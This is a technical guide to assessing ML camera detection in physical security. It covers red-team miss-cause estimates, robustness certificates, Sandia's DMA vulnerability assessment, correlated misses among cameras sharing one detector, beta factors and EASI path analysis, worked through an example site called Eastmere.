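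The Good-Turing estimate for Eastmere is a 3 in 20 chance that the next miss has a new cause. Three of the 20 misses had a cause that no other miss shared, so 3 in 20 would have had a new cause to someone who had seen only the other 19. If the next miss arises in the same way as these 20, it has about the same chance of having a new cause.

A related formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the minimum number of causes that nobody has seen yet. It squares the number of causes seen once, then divides by double the number seen twice. If two of Eastmere's causes occurred twice, the estimate is 3² / (2 × 2), or about two unseen causes.

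Both methods assume that future misses come from the same process as past ones, and an adversary breaks that assumption. If the camera misses 9% of ordinary crossings, and 15% of those misses have causes that nobody has seen, the unseen causes account for only about 1.4% of ordinary crossings. But an adversary who discovers one of these causes can use it every time. The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of ordinary misses that unseen causes produce, but it does not measure how easily an adversary could find one.

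Red-team results do not fit the assumption either, because the estimate of undiscovered causes depends on the team's habits rather than on the detector. A team that repeats each success to confirm it will see every cause at least twice, which makes the estimate zero, while a team that moves to a new idea after each success will see every cause once, which makes it 100%.

Comparing two teams' findings avoids this problem. If one team finds six weaknesses, another finds five, and three are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about ten, and the two teams have found eight of them. But this calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. Teams with similar training tend to find the same ones, which makes the estimated total too low. A large overlap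 is therefore only weak evidence that few weaknesses remain, though a small one is still a clear sign that there are more to find.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Testing covers only the images that the testers try. Certified robustness methods prove something about every image in a defined set. A typical certificate is a proof that the network's output for a particular image will stay the same as long as the pixels change by no more than a stated amount. Researchers developed these methods in response to adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to make a network give the wrong answer.

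One approach calculates the range of values that each stage of the network could produce if every pixel varied within its limits. If the final score for "person" stays above the threshold throughout its range, the network is certain to detect the person in any image within those limits. The calculated ranges tend to widen at each stage, so for a large network the calculation may fail to prove that a detection is stable even when it is.

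Another approach, randomised smoothing, copes better with large networks. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the majority answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, that answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The software estimates p from a limited number of copies, so it uses a lower confidence bound for p. The certificate therefore has a confidence level, as the result of a sensor test does.

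On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then R is 0.58. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has about 150,000 values, so an alteration of this size spread evenly would change each value by 0.0015. This is less than half the step between the 256 brightness levels that ordinary cameras record. Rain, a different coat or a different posture would change the image far more.

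Researchers have been extending smoothing to object detectors since about 2020. Detectors are harder to certify than networks that assign one label to a whole image, because the proof has to cover the position of each box as well as its score. Another type of certificate covers any change within a small part of the image. Both types cover changes to pixels, but the assessor needs to know about changes to the intruder and the scene, and there is no simple way to translate "a person of 150 to 185 cm, crawling in rain" into a limit on pixel values.

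Each certificate also applies to only one image. If a supplier reports that 70% of test images have one, a new image from Eastmere may or may not have one. The yard camera raises an alarm only after ten high-scoring frames in one track, so certificates for ten frames of a recorded crossing would guarantee an alarm only if the tracking software was certain to link the boxes. Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. With 100 noisy copies of each frame, 30 cameras at ten frames a second would require 30,000 runs of the network every second.

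Certificates can still be useful for small disturbances that an engineer can describe as pixel changes, such as electronic noise in the camera. If a supplier offers one, the assessor should ask which changes it covers, how large they can be, and whether the proof applies to the installed software or to a smoothed version that the site will not run. A certificate for pixel changes does not replace test crossings by people and should not raise the PD in the assessment.

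### The vulnerability assessment of DMA

DMA detected all 140 intruders in the trial beyond a perimeter fence, but the intruders were testers who used prescribed movements. In July 2024, Sandia discussed its test results with the NRC. According to Russell's 2025 plan, the NRC wanted a vulnerability assessment to find out whether the algorithm had unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed.

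Under the plan, the team is briefed on the sensors and the algorithm, discusses ways to cross undetected, then tries them and records the results on video. Russell expected to repeat this cycle several times. A group of Sandia's security specialists and DMA's developers would go first, followed by people from other agencies over about a month in March or April 2026.

The briefing makes this a demanding test, because few real adversaries would know as much about the system. If briefed testers find no weakness, that is better evidence than the same result from testers who know nothing about the system. But a patient adversary might have much longer than a month, and the developers may share the assumptions that led to a weakness, which is why the outside teams matter. Russell listed the NRC's specialists as essential and the others, including adversary teams from the Departments of Energy and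 Defense, as "nice to have".

Travel budgets were uncertain when Russell wrote the plan, so as a fallback, outside specialists could propose ideas by video conference and the DMA team would carry them out. This would bring in more ideas, but it is weaker than having the specialists present, since people may find it harder to improve on an attempt they did not see for themselves. It would also leave the attacks to the developers' own team.

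For each successful attempt, the analysts would determine whether the cause was a limitation of a sensor or of the algorithm. Because DMA fuses data from multiple sensors, it may still detect an intruder whom one sensor misses. Which part failed matters for the repair, because a new algorithm cannot recover information that no sensor recorded, but it does not affect PD.

If the findings lead to software changes, the plan requires repeating the baseline tests to check that detection and nuisance alarms have not become worse. This is sensible, but the baseline has only 11 crossings for each type of target. If a change lowered the PD for runners to 0.90, the system would still detect all 11 runners 31% of the time. The baseline tests also do not show whether the repair works. To check that, testers would need to repeat the successful attempt with variations, because the change may have corrected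 only the exact case they found.

The plan covers only intruders on the ground, on a site that Sandia would mow but not level, and excludes drones and swimmers. It also excludes cyber attacks because the code was still in development. In a 2026 presentation, Russell expected commercialisation to finish in September 2028.

Sandia also had to decide how to record weaknesses without revealing them. In the field, testers would label the attempts Test 1, Test 2 and so on, and record only "detected" or "not detected". Those lists would be unclassified, but combining one with descriptions of the attempts might make it classified. Russell expected most of the final report to be controlled but unclassified, with any vulnerabilities probably in a secret appendix.

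This arrangement protects sites that use the system, but Management Sciences, the small company that wrote the code, might not be allowed to learn what it needs to fix because none of its staff have security clearances. Russell planned to raise this with the classification offices early in the 2026 financial year.

An assessor could also misuse the unclassified list by treating its detection rate as a PD. If the list showed 57 detections in 60 attempts, a PD of 95% would be wrong because the teams would have used different tactics, chosen for their chance of success. Three misses of the same tactic would be far more serious than three unrelated misses, and only someone with access to the descriptions could tell which had happened.

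Russell's April 2026 presentation gave June as the expected completion date for the assessment. No results or notice of completion appear to have been published by early October. The plan would keep most of the report out of public view whatever the teams found, so the lack of published results is not evidence of whether they found weaknesses. A site that wants to rely on DMA should ask Sandia or the NRC for the controlled report, and check which software version it covers and whether the outside teams took part.

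## When many cameras share one detection model

An analyst who multiplies the miss probabilities of several sensors assumes that they miss independently. That assumption is especially doubtful for a shared model, which is a single trained detector running on many cameras.

### What the cameras have in common

Cameras can miss the same intruder for several reasons, and a second viewing angle helps with only some of them:

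| What the cameras share | How it can cause joint misses | Does a different viewing angle help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network gives low scores to a certain posture or background | Often, if the person looks more like the training images from the other side |
| Training data | Two different networks learned from the same images, few of which show crawlers | Sometimes, but not if crawlers are rare from every angle |
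| Threshold | Someone raises the setting on all cameras to reduce nuisance alarms | Only if the second view gives a much higher score |
| Software update | A faulty tracking rule reaches every camera on the same night | Hardly |
| Server | One overloaded computer skips frames from all the cameras | No |
| Weather | Fog hides the person from every camera | Not in fog, but low sun dazzles only the cameras that face it |

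The intruder is also the same person in the same clothes at every camera, so an appearance that produces a low score at the fence may do so again in the yard.

Buying a second product with different weights does not necessarily remove gaps in the training data. In *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*, Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) examined software that reads gauges or detects fires in nuclear plants. They point out that developers often train on public image collections, and that the overlap between these collections cannot always be determined. Many developers also start from the same ready-made networks for extracting image features. Two unrelated suppliers may therefore sell detectors with many of the same weaknesses.

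### Why difficult conditions produce joint misses

Two detectors that share only the conditions around them can still miss together more often than the product of their individual miss probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered a population of programmers writing to the same specification and let θ be the share of their programs that fail on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. For a sensor, θ can stand for the probability of a miss in a given condition.

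Suppose that within any one condition the two detectors miss independently. Both then miss with probability θ². The overall probability that both miss is the mean of θ², with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. The variance of θ is, by definition, the mean of θ² minus the square of the mean, so:

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

An analyst who assumes independence would use the square of the mean. A variance cannot be negative, so the true probability is never lower than this square. The two are equal only if θ is the same in every condition that occurs. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low average failure rate does not imply independence, because the error depends on how much θ varies.

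Suppose two cameras at Eastmere each have a miss probability of 0.01 in 95% of conditions and 0.5 in the other 5%. The average is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345, which gives a respectable average PD of about 0.97. The probability that both miss is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0126. The same calculation with cubes gives the result for three cameras:

| Cameras | All miss | All miss, if independent |
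|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| 2 | 1.26% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.004% |

The product understates joint misses by a factor of about ten for two cameras and 150 for three. A miss by the first camera is evidence that conditions are difficult, because 72% of its misses occur in the difficult 5%. The chance that the second camera also misses therefore rises from 3.45% to 37%. (An intruder who waits for difficult conditions gets past both cameras 25% of the time.)

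Beyond the second camera, nearly all joint misses occur in difficult conditions, where each extra camera only halves them. Eastmere would need ten cameras to reduce joint misses to 0.005%, about what three independent cameras would achieve. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect in an invented example, in which programs vote on the answer and each fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Five programs would be enough to get the vote's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with the variation in θ that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17.

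Cameras with the same weights can do even worse than these figures. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model, by Hughes, for identical hardware, such as two pumps that have to start under the same conditions. Identical pumps can behave differently because of small physical differences. Software does not usually vary in this way, so the same weights would give two identical images the same score, and any independence between the cameras has to come from differences in their images.

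Suppose the miss probability in the difficult conditions is 0.5 because half the intruders there crawl, and the network never detects a crawler in those conditions from any angle. A second camera then misses the same half, so 2.5% of all intruders get past both cameras instead of 1.26%. Adding a third or a tenth camera makes almost no difference. If crawlers are hard to detect only from the front, a side view can reduce joint misses. In the formula, different viewing angles make misses more independent within a condition, but they do not remove the variance between conditions.

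### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model with one number, β (beta). Littlewood defines β as the probability that, if one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. If each of n layers misses with probability q, the model divides q into a common part, βq, and an independent part, (1 − β)q. The probability that all the layers miss is approximately:

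βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 0.1, a β of 0.1 and three layers, the probability that every layer misses is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. If the layers missed independently, it would be 0.1%. Almost all of the 1.1% comes from the 0.01 for common misses, which extra layers do not reduce.

The model is attractive because it needs only one additional number, but an assessor needs a source for that number. Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study that claimed some supporting data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. In the three-layer example, that range gives a joint miss probability between 0.8% and 4%. The range comes from failures of conventional equipment, so it is not evidence about cameras that share a trained network.

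Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Work that removes ordinary failures may leave common-cause failures in place, so that β rises. This could easily happen with a learned detector. Suppose a supplier retrains Eastmere's network and reduces its miss probability from 0.01 to 0.001 in ordinary conditions, but leaves it at 0.5 in difficult ones. Each camera's average miss rate falls by a quarter, from 3.45% to 2.6%, but the rate at which two cameras both miss falls only from 1.26% to 1.25%. β would have to rise from 0.35 to 0.47 to match this joint rate, so an assessor who kept the old value would overestimate how much the retraining had reduced joint misses.

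A β that fits two cameras may also be wrong for three. With β = 0.35, the predicted probability that all three cameras in the example miss together is 1.2%, twice the correct figure. The prediction is too high because a common cause disables every camera in the beta-factor model, while each camera in the example still has an even chance of detecting the intruder in difficult conditions.

The beta factor is more useful for testing how much dependence a site could tolerate. If Eastmere has three layers that each miss 10% of intrusions, and can accept all three missing the same intrusion no more than 0.5% of the time, β must be no higher than about 0.04. That is below the range for which the hardware study claimed data, so the site would need strong evidence before relying on a β that low.

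### Experiments with diverse software

One way to reduce dependence is to have different people develop the software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether this makes failures independent. Students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

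Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at 99% confidence.

Individual pairs differed widely from the averages. One Virginian program failed on 323 cases, and one Californian program failed on all of them. Another Californian program failed on 260 cases, but never on the same case as a Virginian one. A buyer who chose two programs at random could have got either kind of pair, and testing each program separately would not have shown which.

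About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The mistake came from the geometry, which was equally easy to get wrong at both universities. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one problem, with fairly short programs. They do not conclude that using several versions is pointless, but their result suggests that separate development is weak evidence of independence.

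Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when developers deliberately use different methods, which is known as forced diversity. They found that different design decisions are likely to make the versions behave differently. Littlewood later applied the same mathematics to hardware. If θA and θB are the miss probabilities of two different designs in a given condition, and they miss independently within it, then:

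P(both miss) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if both designs tend to do badly in the same conditions. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and the two then miss together even less often than independent sensors would. Suppose Eastmere wants to add a second sensor to one of the cameras in the earlier example:

| Second sensor | Miss rate, ordinary conditions | Miss rate, difficult conditions | Average miss rate | Both miss |
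|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with the same model | 1% | 50% | 3.45% | 1.26% |
| Camera with a different model | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 0.51% |
| Fence sensor | 4% | 1% | 3.85% | 0.06% |

The fence sensor has the lowest average PD of the three, but adding it results in one-twentieth the rate of joint misses that adding a second camera with the same detection model does. An assessor who compared only the average PDs would choose the wrong sensor.

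### Shared errors in trained vision models

Researchers who compare trained vision models often measure shared mistakes with Cohen's kappa (κ), also called error consistency. As *LAION-C* (2025) explains, κ compares how often two classifiers agree (both right or both wrong) with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The two cameras with the 1.26% joint miss rate have a κ of 0.34.

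Running the same weights twice shows how repeatable a network's errors are. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on the same 300 images, asking them to follow paths through each picture. These models choose their answers partly at random, so the runs could differ, but κ between runs of the same model was between 0.64 and 0.96. Most of the errors therefore came from the model and the image. Two cameras never deliver identical images, so their κ could be lower.

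Models with different weights can also share errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared models on images, text and tables. In the tests on tables, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlation between two neural networks was strong. Different models can make similar errors because they rely on the same highly predictive features. The study also examined how errors in foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, carry over to the specialised models developers build from them. An assessor should therefore ask which network each supplier started from, as well as who did the final training.

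The errors of better models are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. This is only indirect evidence for cameras, because the models process language and because two detectors can miss the same intruder for different reasons. But it fits Littlewood's concern that shared failures may be the last to disappear.

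*LAION-C* found a κ of only 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people, so an operator watching live video might notice some intruders the software misses. At most sites this would not help much, because operators look at a zone mainly after an alarm.

An assessor should not use κ as the main measure of joint misses. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ with human observers is forced towards zero. Unequal PDs can also keep κ low, even when the detectors' misses overlap as much as possible. Suppose one camera misses 10% of intruders and a better one misses 1%, all of whom the first camera also misses. The worse camera adds nothing to the better one, but κ is only 0.17. The joint miss rate is clearer because it is 1%, the same as the better camera's own miss rate.

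### Choosing sensors that fail differently

The NRC's 1997 guide recommends that combined sensor systems use dissimilar detection techniques, because an intruder then has to defeat two kinds of sensing at once. When cameras use a learned detector, adding a microwave link or taut-wire fence also helps because it has no training data and is unaffected by gaps in the detector's training.

Different types of sensor can still share a weakness. According to the same guide, fog can scatter the beams of an active infrared sensor, which raises an alarm when someone interrupts a beam. At a foggy site, that sensor and an ordinary camera may perform poorly on the same mornings. The assessor should use the records from the PD trials to compare the conditions in which each sensor is weak, and look for a second sensor that works well in the conditions where the first does not.

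Software that processes the sensors' outputs can also remove the benefit of using different types of sensor. If the camera's network also filters the fence sensor's alarms, a crawling intruder it cannot recognise will get past both layers, even if the fence sensor works perfectly. Russell describes DMA as a way to create a "multi-physics sensor system", but all the sensors share its algorithm. Testers therefore need to record the fused alarm as well as each sensor's output.

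If a site has to rely on cameras alone, Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest using models with different architectures and training data, or adding a thermal camera. They warn that independence may still be hard to demonstrate, because many models use similar networks and overlapping public data. Buying from two suppliers is not enough by itself either, because products from different vendors can contain the same components, which de Peralta and Hutton (2026) call "hidden homogeneity" in *Use of AI/ML to Assess Cyber Vulnerabilities*. They are studying whether a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, could reveal such overlaps in reactor equipment. For a learned detector, the list would also need to cover the starting network and the training images, which suppliers may regard as proprietary.

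Diversity can also decrease over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. If Eastmere sends the same recorded misses to two suppliers for retraining, both detectors should improve on those cases, but the remaining misses may overlap more. The site would have to measure joint misses again to find out whether the pair had improved.

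How a site combines two detectors also affects the result. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared combinations of different models, or of different cameras on the same vehicle, using scenes from a driving simulator. They measured the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, these shares are two thirds and one third. Any voting rule gives a result between these limits, because no rule can recover an object that every detector missed.

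For an intrusion alarm, accepting an alarm from either detector gives the highest PD, but it also adds up their nuisance alarms. Two cameras that each produce 0.9 nuisance alarms a day for different reasons would together produce 1.8, well above Eastmere's limit of one. Nagao and Machida's scores combine missed objects with false detections, so an assessor who uses their method should count the misses separately.

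### Measuring joint misses

Testing sensors separately cannot show how often they miss the same intruder. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem for image classifiers tested on clean and altered versions of the same images. The two success rates only set limits on how many images a classifier gets right in both versions. If one camera misses 16 of 400 intruders and another misses 18, the number missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 16.

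The solution is to record every sensor on each crossing. At Eastmere, this means that a tester walks the whole route, past the fence and through the yard, and continues after the first alarm. The log gives each run a number and records a detection or a miss for every sensor, with the clocks synchronised so that testers can match alarms to runs. Suppose 400 runs past two cameras give these results:

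| | Camera B detects | Camera B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A detects | 372 | 12 |
| Camera A misses | 10 | 6 |

If the cameras missed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 16 × 18 / 400, or about 0.7. Six or more would occur by chance fewer than 1 time in 10,000, provided that the runs themselves are independent. The observed joint miss rate is 1.5%, with an upper confidence bound of about 3%.

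The conditions in the log help explain the result. Suppose 40 of the runs took place on rainy nights, when each camera missed ten people and both missed the same five. If an analyst multiplies the two cameras' miss rates by each other and by the number of runs, separately for rainy nights and other weather, the expected joint misses add up to 2.6 instead of 0.7. Rain therefore explains part of the excess. The rest could be due to chance or to something else the cameras share, such as difficulty with a particular coat, which the assessor can look for in the video.

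Finding strong dependence takes far fewer crossings than ruling it out. In 300 crossings with a natural mix of conditions, the two cameras with a joint miss rate of 1.26% would average about four joint misses, while independent cameras with the same PDs would average 0.4. Three or more joint misses would occur in 73% of such trials with the dependent cameras and in fewer than 1% with independent ones. To show that the joint miss rate is no higher than the 0.12% predicted by independence, the site would need about 2,500 crossings without a joint miss. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% would take 299 crossings without one.

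These totals assume that difficult conditions make up their natural share of the test, and repeated runs by the same people or on the same night add less information. If the assessor suspects a particular condition, testing it directly is more efficient. Sixty crossings in the difficult 5% of conditions would produce about 15 joint misses, enough to estimate their contribution to the overall joint-miss rate at 1.25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The other 95% of conditions still need their own crossings, and 60 crossings there without a joint miss would rule out only joint-miss rates above 4.9% in those conditions.

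With three or more sensors, the assessor cannot work out from results for pairs how often every sensor misses the same intruder. If each pair of three sensors misses 1% of intruders together, all three might miss the same 1%, or all three might never miss the same intruder. The log therefore needs one row per run and one column per sensor, so that the assessor can count the runs in which every sensor missed the intruder.

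## Putting the estimate into the path analysis

The simplest calculation of the probability of interruption (PI) treats each alarm as either timely or too late. But guards' response times and intruders' speeds vary, so an alarm that leaves a minute to spare on average may still come too late. The Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, presented in *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), accounts for this variation. It ran on a pocket calculator, and many later tools build on it.

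### The EASI formula

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. They describe a route as a series of tasks, such as crossing a yard or getting through a door, with sensors at the start of some tasks. The probability that sensor i alerts the guards is

A(i) = D(i) × C

Here D(i) is the sensor's detection probability and C is the probability that the message reaches the guards. EASI has no separate term for assessment, so D(i) has to include it. Then:

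PI = Σ R(i) × A(i) × [1 − A(1)] × … × [1 − A(i − 1)], summed over all sensors

Each term is the probability that sensor i is the first to alert the guards, multiplied by R(i), the probability that they then arrive in time.

To find R(i), EASI treats the time the intruder still needs and the time the guards need as independent and normally distributed. Let μ be the average time to spare, which is the intruder's average remaining time minus the guards' average time. Let σ² be the variance of the guards' time plus the variances of all the intruder's remaining tasks. R is the probability that the time to spare is above zero, which EASI approximates as

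R ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7μ/σ))

One of Bennett and Sasser's examples has three sensors, with detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.97 and 0.97 in the order the intruder reaches them. Communication succeeds 90% of the time, and the guards take 4 minutes on average to arrive. When the first sensor alarms, the intruder still needs 7.6 minutes, so R is almost 1. At the second sensor, the intruder needs only 3.6 minutes. The guards are 0.4 minutes late on average, with a σ of 0.355 minutes, so R is 0.13. At the last sensor, the intruder needs only six more seconds, so that sensor adds nothing to PI. PI is therefore 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.128, or 0.35, even though two of the three sensors are excellent. Raising the first sensor's detection probability to 0.8 would increase PI to 0.75, while halving the guards' average time instead would increase it to 0.91.

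In the formula, communication succeeds or fails independently at each sensor. With a C of 0.9 and two perfect sensors that both leave plenty of time for a response, PI is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. But if messages fail because a shared radio is dead throughout the intrusion, both alarms are lost together and the correct figure is 0.90. Treating sensors that share a trained model as independent causes the same kind of error.

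### The critical detection point

The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, Sandia teaching material from 2007, also uses a simpler method. To find the critical detection point, the analyst adds up the delays backwards from the target until they exceed the guards' response time, then takes the last sensor before that point. R is 1 for that sensor and all earlier ones, and 0 for all later ones, so PI is 1 minus the product of the miss probabilities of the sensors with R = 1.

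In the course's example, five actions take 6, 84, 120, 84 and 20 seconds, and guards need 120 seconds. Each action has a sensor that alarms when the action ends. The intruder needs another 224 seconds after the second action but 104 after the third, so only the first two sensors can alarm in time. Their detection probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6, and PI is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.64.

The timing of an alarm within an action can matter as much as PD. An alarm at the start of a five-minute crawl gives the guards almost five minutes more than one at the end. If the sensors in this example alarmed when each action began, the third sensor, with a PD of 0.7, would also be timely, and PI would be 0.89. Bennett and Sasser place sensors at the start of tasks, while the course's example places them at the end. For a camera that needs several good frames, the assessor should use the alarm times from the test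 log.

The sharp cut-off can also mislead when the margin is small. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia exercise, an intruder needs 164 seconds after the critical detection point and guards take 146 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 44. The simple method would give a PI of 0.78 after allowing for communication, but EASI gives 0.54 because guards often take longer than average. In Bennett and Sasser's example, the simple method's estimate is too low, at 0.27 instead of 0.35, because it ignores the times when guards respond fast enough to a late alarm.

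### Searching for the weakest path

An adversary sequence diagram lists the areas between the site boundary and the target, and the layers of doors, fences, walls and other elements that separate them. A path uses one element from each layer. The course's sample facility has six layers, with two, three, three, two, two and one elements, which gives 72 paths in. A thief also has to leave, so there are 72², or 5,184, combinations of entry and exit paths.

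Analysts began using computers early on to search for the weakest path. *A Path Enumeration Program (ENUMPTH) for Physical Protection Effectiveness Evaluation* is a user's guide to one of the older programs, which listed the paths with the lowest PI. Sandia National Laboratories' *PathTrace* describes a current tool in which an analyst draws barriers and sensor coverage on a site plan. The software then finds the quickest, stealthiest and most vulnerable paths and calculates PI for each.

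Other tools simulate the whole attack, including the fight between guards and intruders. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) recommends putting detection probabilities directly into these simulations and running each scenario several hundred times. If one sensor misses an intruder, the intruder continues until another sensor detects them or the attack succeeds.

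These tools add geometry, speed and realism, but Sandia's description of PathTrace mentions no way to enter correlated misses. The training material tells analysts to multiply the sensors' miss probabilities. Assuming independence also makes the search easier, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so software can give each sensor a fixed "length" and look for the shortest route. If misses are correlated, a sensor's length depends on which sensors the intruder has already passed.

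An analyst can work around this by running the tool once for each condition, such as ordinary weather and heavy rain at night, with the PDs measured in that condition. The ordinary formula is valid within each condition if the sensors miss independently there. The analyst can then average a path's PI over the conditions or take the lowest. The equivalent in an attack simulation is to draw the condition once per run and use the matching PD for every sensor. Drawing each sensor's result separately from its average PD would again treat the misses as independent, and adding more runs would not correct this.

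### Two cameras with one model, then a microwave link

On another route at Eastmere, an intruder passes an outer camera, an inner camera and then a microwave link beside the building. The cameras run the same model. As in the two-condition example, each misses 1% of intruders in ordinary conditions and 50% in the difficult 5%, which gives it an average PD of 0.9655. The link has a PD of 0.9 in all conditions.

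The chances that guards arrive in time after alarms from the outer camera, the inner camera and the link are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. If σ is one minute at each, EASI gives these values when the guards have 104 seconds to spare on average at the outer camera and 49 at the inner one, and are 30 seconds late at the link. Assessment and communication always succeed. The table shows how much each sensor contributes to PI:

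| First alarm comes from | Independent misses | Two-condition model | Adversary chooses difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer camera | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.475 |
| Inner camera | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| Microwave link | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| **PI** | **0.944** | **0.938** | **0.743** |

Correlation alone lowers PI by only 0.006, because the outer camera contributes nearly all of PI and its contribution, 0.9655 × 0.95, does not depend on the other sensors. Correlation can affect only the 3.45% of intruders whom the outer camera misses. Even if the inner camera missed exactly the same people, PI would still be 0.927. Most failures on this route occur because guards arrive too late after an alarm from the outer camera. This happens in 4.8% of intrusions, out of a total failure rate of 6.2% in the two-condition model.

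An adversary who chooses the difficult conditions lowers the outer camera's PD from 0.9655 to 0.5, which nearly halves the largest contribution. The later sensors detect most of the intruders the camera misses, but often too late for the guards to stop them.

Correlation matters much more when every alarm is timely and the site relies on several sensors to make failures rare. If guards always arrived in time on this route, the independent calculation would give one failure in 8,400 intrusions, and the two-condition model one in 800. PI differs by only about 0.001, but the failure rate is about ten times as high in the two-condition model. Correlation can also change PI considerably when each sensor is mediocre. Three timely cameras with a PD of 0.7 each give a PI of 0.973 if they miss independently, and 0.7 if they all miss the same people.

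When the adversary cannot tell when the sensors are weak, correlation between sensor failures matters more than the adversary's choice of when to intrude. Suppose each camera misses 1% of intruders in all weather, but an overloaded server stops both cameras 1% of the time, with no outward sign. If the link is also timely, assuming independence gives one failure in about 25,000 intrusions, but the correct figure is about one in 1,000. An outsider has no way to choose the moments when the server is overloaded, though an insider might.

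The order of the sensors also affects the result. If Eastmere could put the microwave link first and the cameras after it, with the same three chances of a timely response, the average PI would fall from 0.938 to 0.933. In the difficult conditions, PI would rise from 0.743 to 0.903, so an analyst who looked only at the average would reject the better layout.

The weakest path can also change with the conditions. If another route had a PI of 0.92 in all weather, it would be the weakest on average, and Eastmere might spend its money there even though the camera route is much weaker in difficult conditions.

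### Carrying uncertainty through to PI

Each PD estimate comes from a limited number of crossings, so PI is also uncertain. An analyst can enter point estimates or lower confidence bounds for PD, or calculate a whole distribution of PI.

Byrum and colleagues want inputs to reflect actual performance instead of an upper or lower threshold. One argument for this is that lower bounds distort comparisons between paths. A sensor that detects 30 out of 30 people has a bound of 0.905, while one that detects 300 out of 300 has a bound of 0.99. If the two sensors are equally good, a search that uses the bounds may find the least tested path instead of the weakest one. The argument for lower bounds is that a site should not take credit for performance it has not demonstrated. An analyst can use point estimates to rank the paths, then check whether the weakest few still meet the requirement with lower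 bounds.

When there are too few tests for 95% confidence, Byrum and colleagues recommend reporting low, best and high values for the detection probability. In their invented data, these are 0.67, 0.86 and 0.98 for a microwave sensor that fails 2 of 20 tests. Running the path analysis with all three shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If PI is acceptable even at 0.67, more test crossings would add little.

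A path analysis that uses lower bounds throughout can still be optimistic. Suppose tests at Eastmere give 290 detections in 300 crossings for the shared camera model and 90 in 100 for the link. The lower bounds are 0.944 and 0.836. If misses are independent, these give a PI of 0.940, slightly above the 0.938 from the two-condition model and far above the 0.743 in difficult conditions. If every alarm were timely, the lower bounds would predict one failure in about 2,000 intrusions, compared with one in 800 under the two-condition model.

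The bounds allow for sampling error in each sensor's average PD, but the analyst still multiplies the miss probabilities as if the misses were independent. More test crossings would make this error worse, because the camera's bound would rise towards 0.9655 and the calculated rate of joint misses would fall towards the value for independent cameras.

Analysts need to take care with a full distribution for the same reason. In a Monte Carlo calculation, the analyst draws a possible PD for each sensor, calculates PI, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the cameras share a model and a set of test results, the analyst should use one draw for both. If the analyst uses the invented results above and treats all PDs between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the tests, about 90% of the calculated PIs lie between 0.940 and 0.947. This narrow range does not include 0.938. Using one draw for both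 cameras raises the average rate of joint misses by only about 9%, whereas the difference between conditions raises it tenfold.

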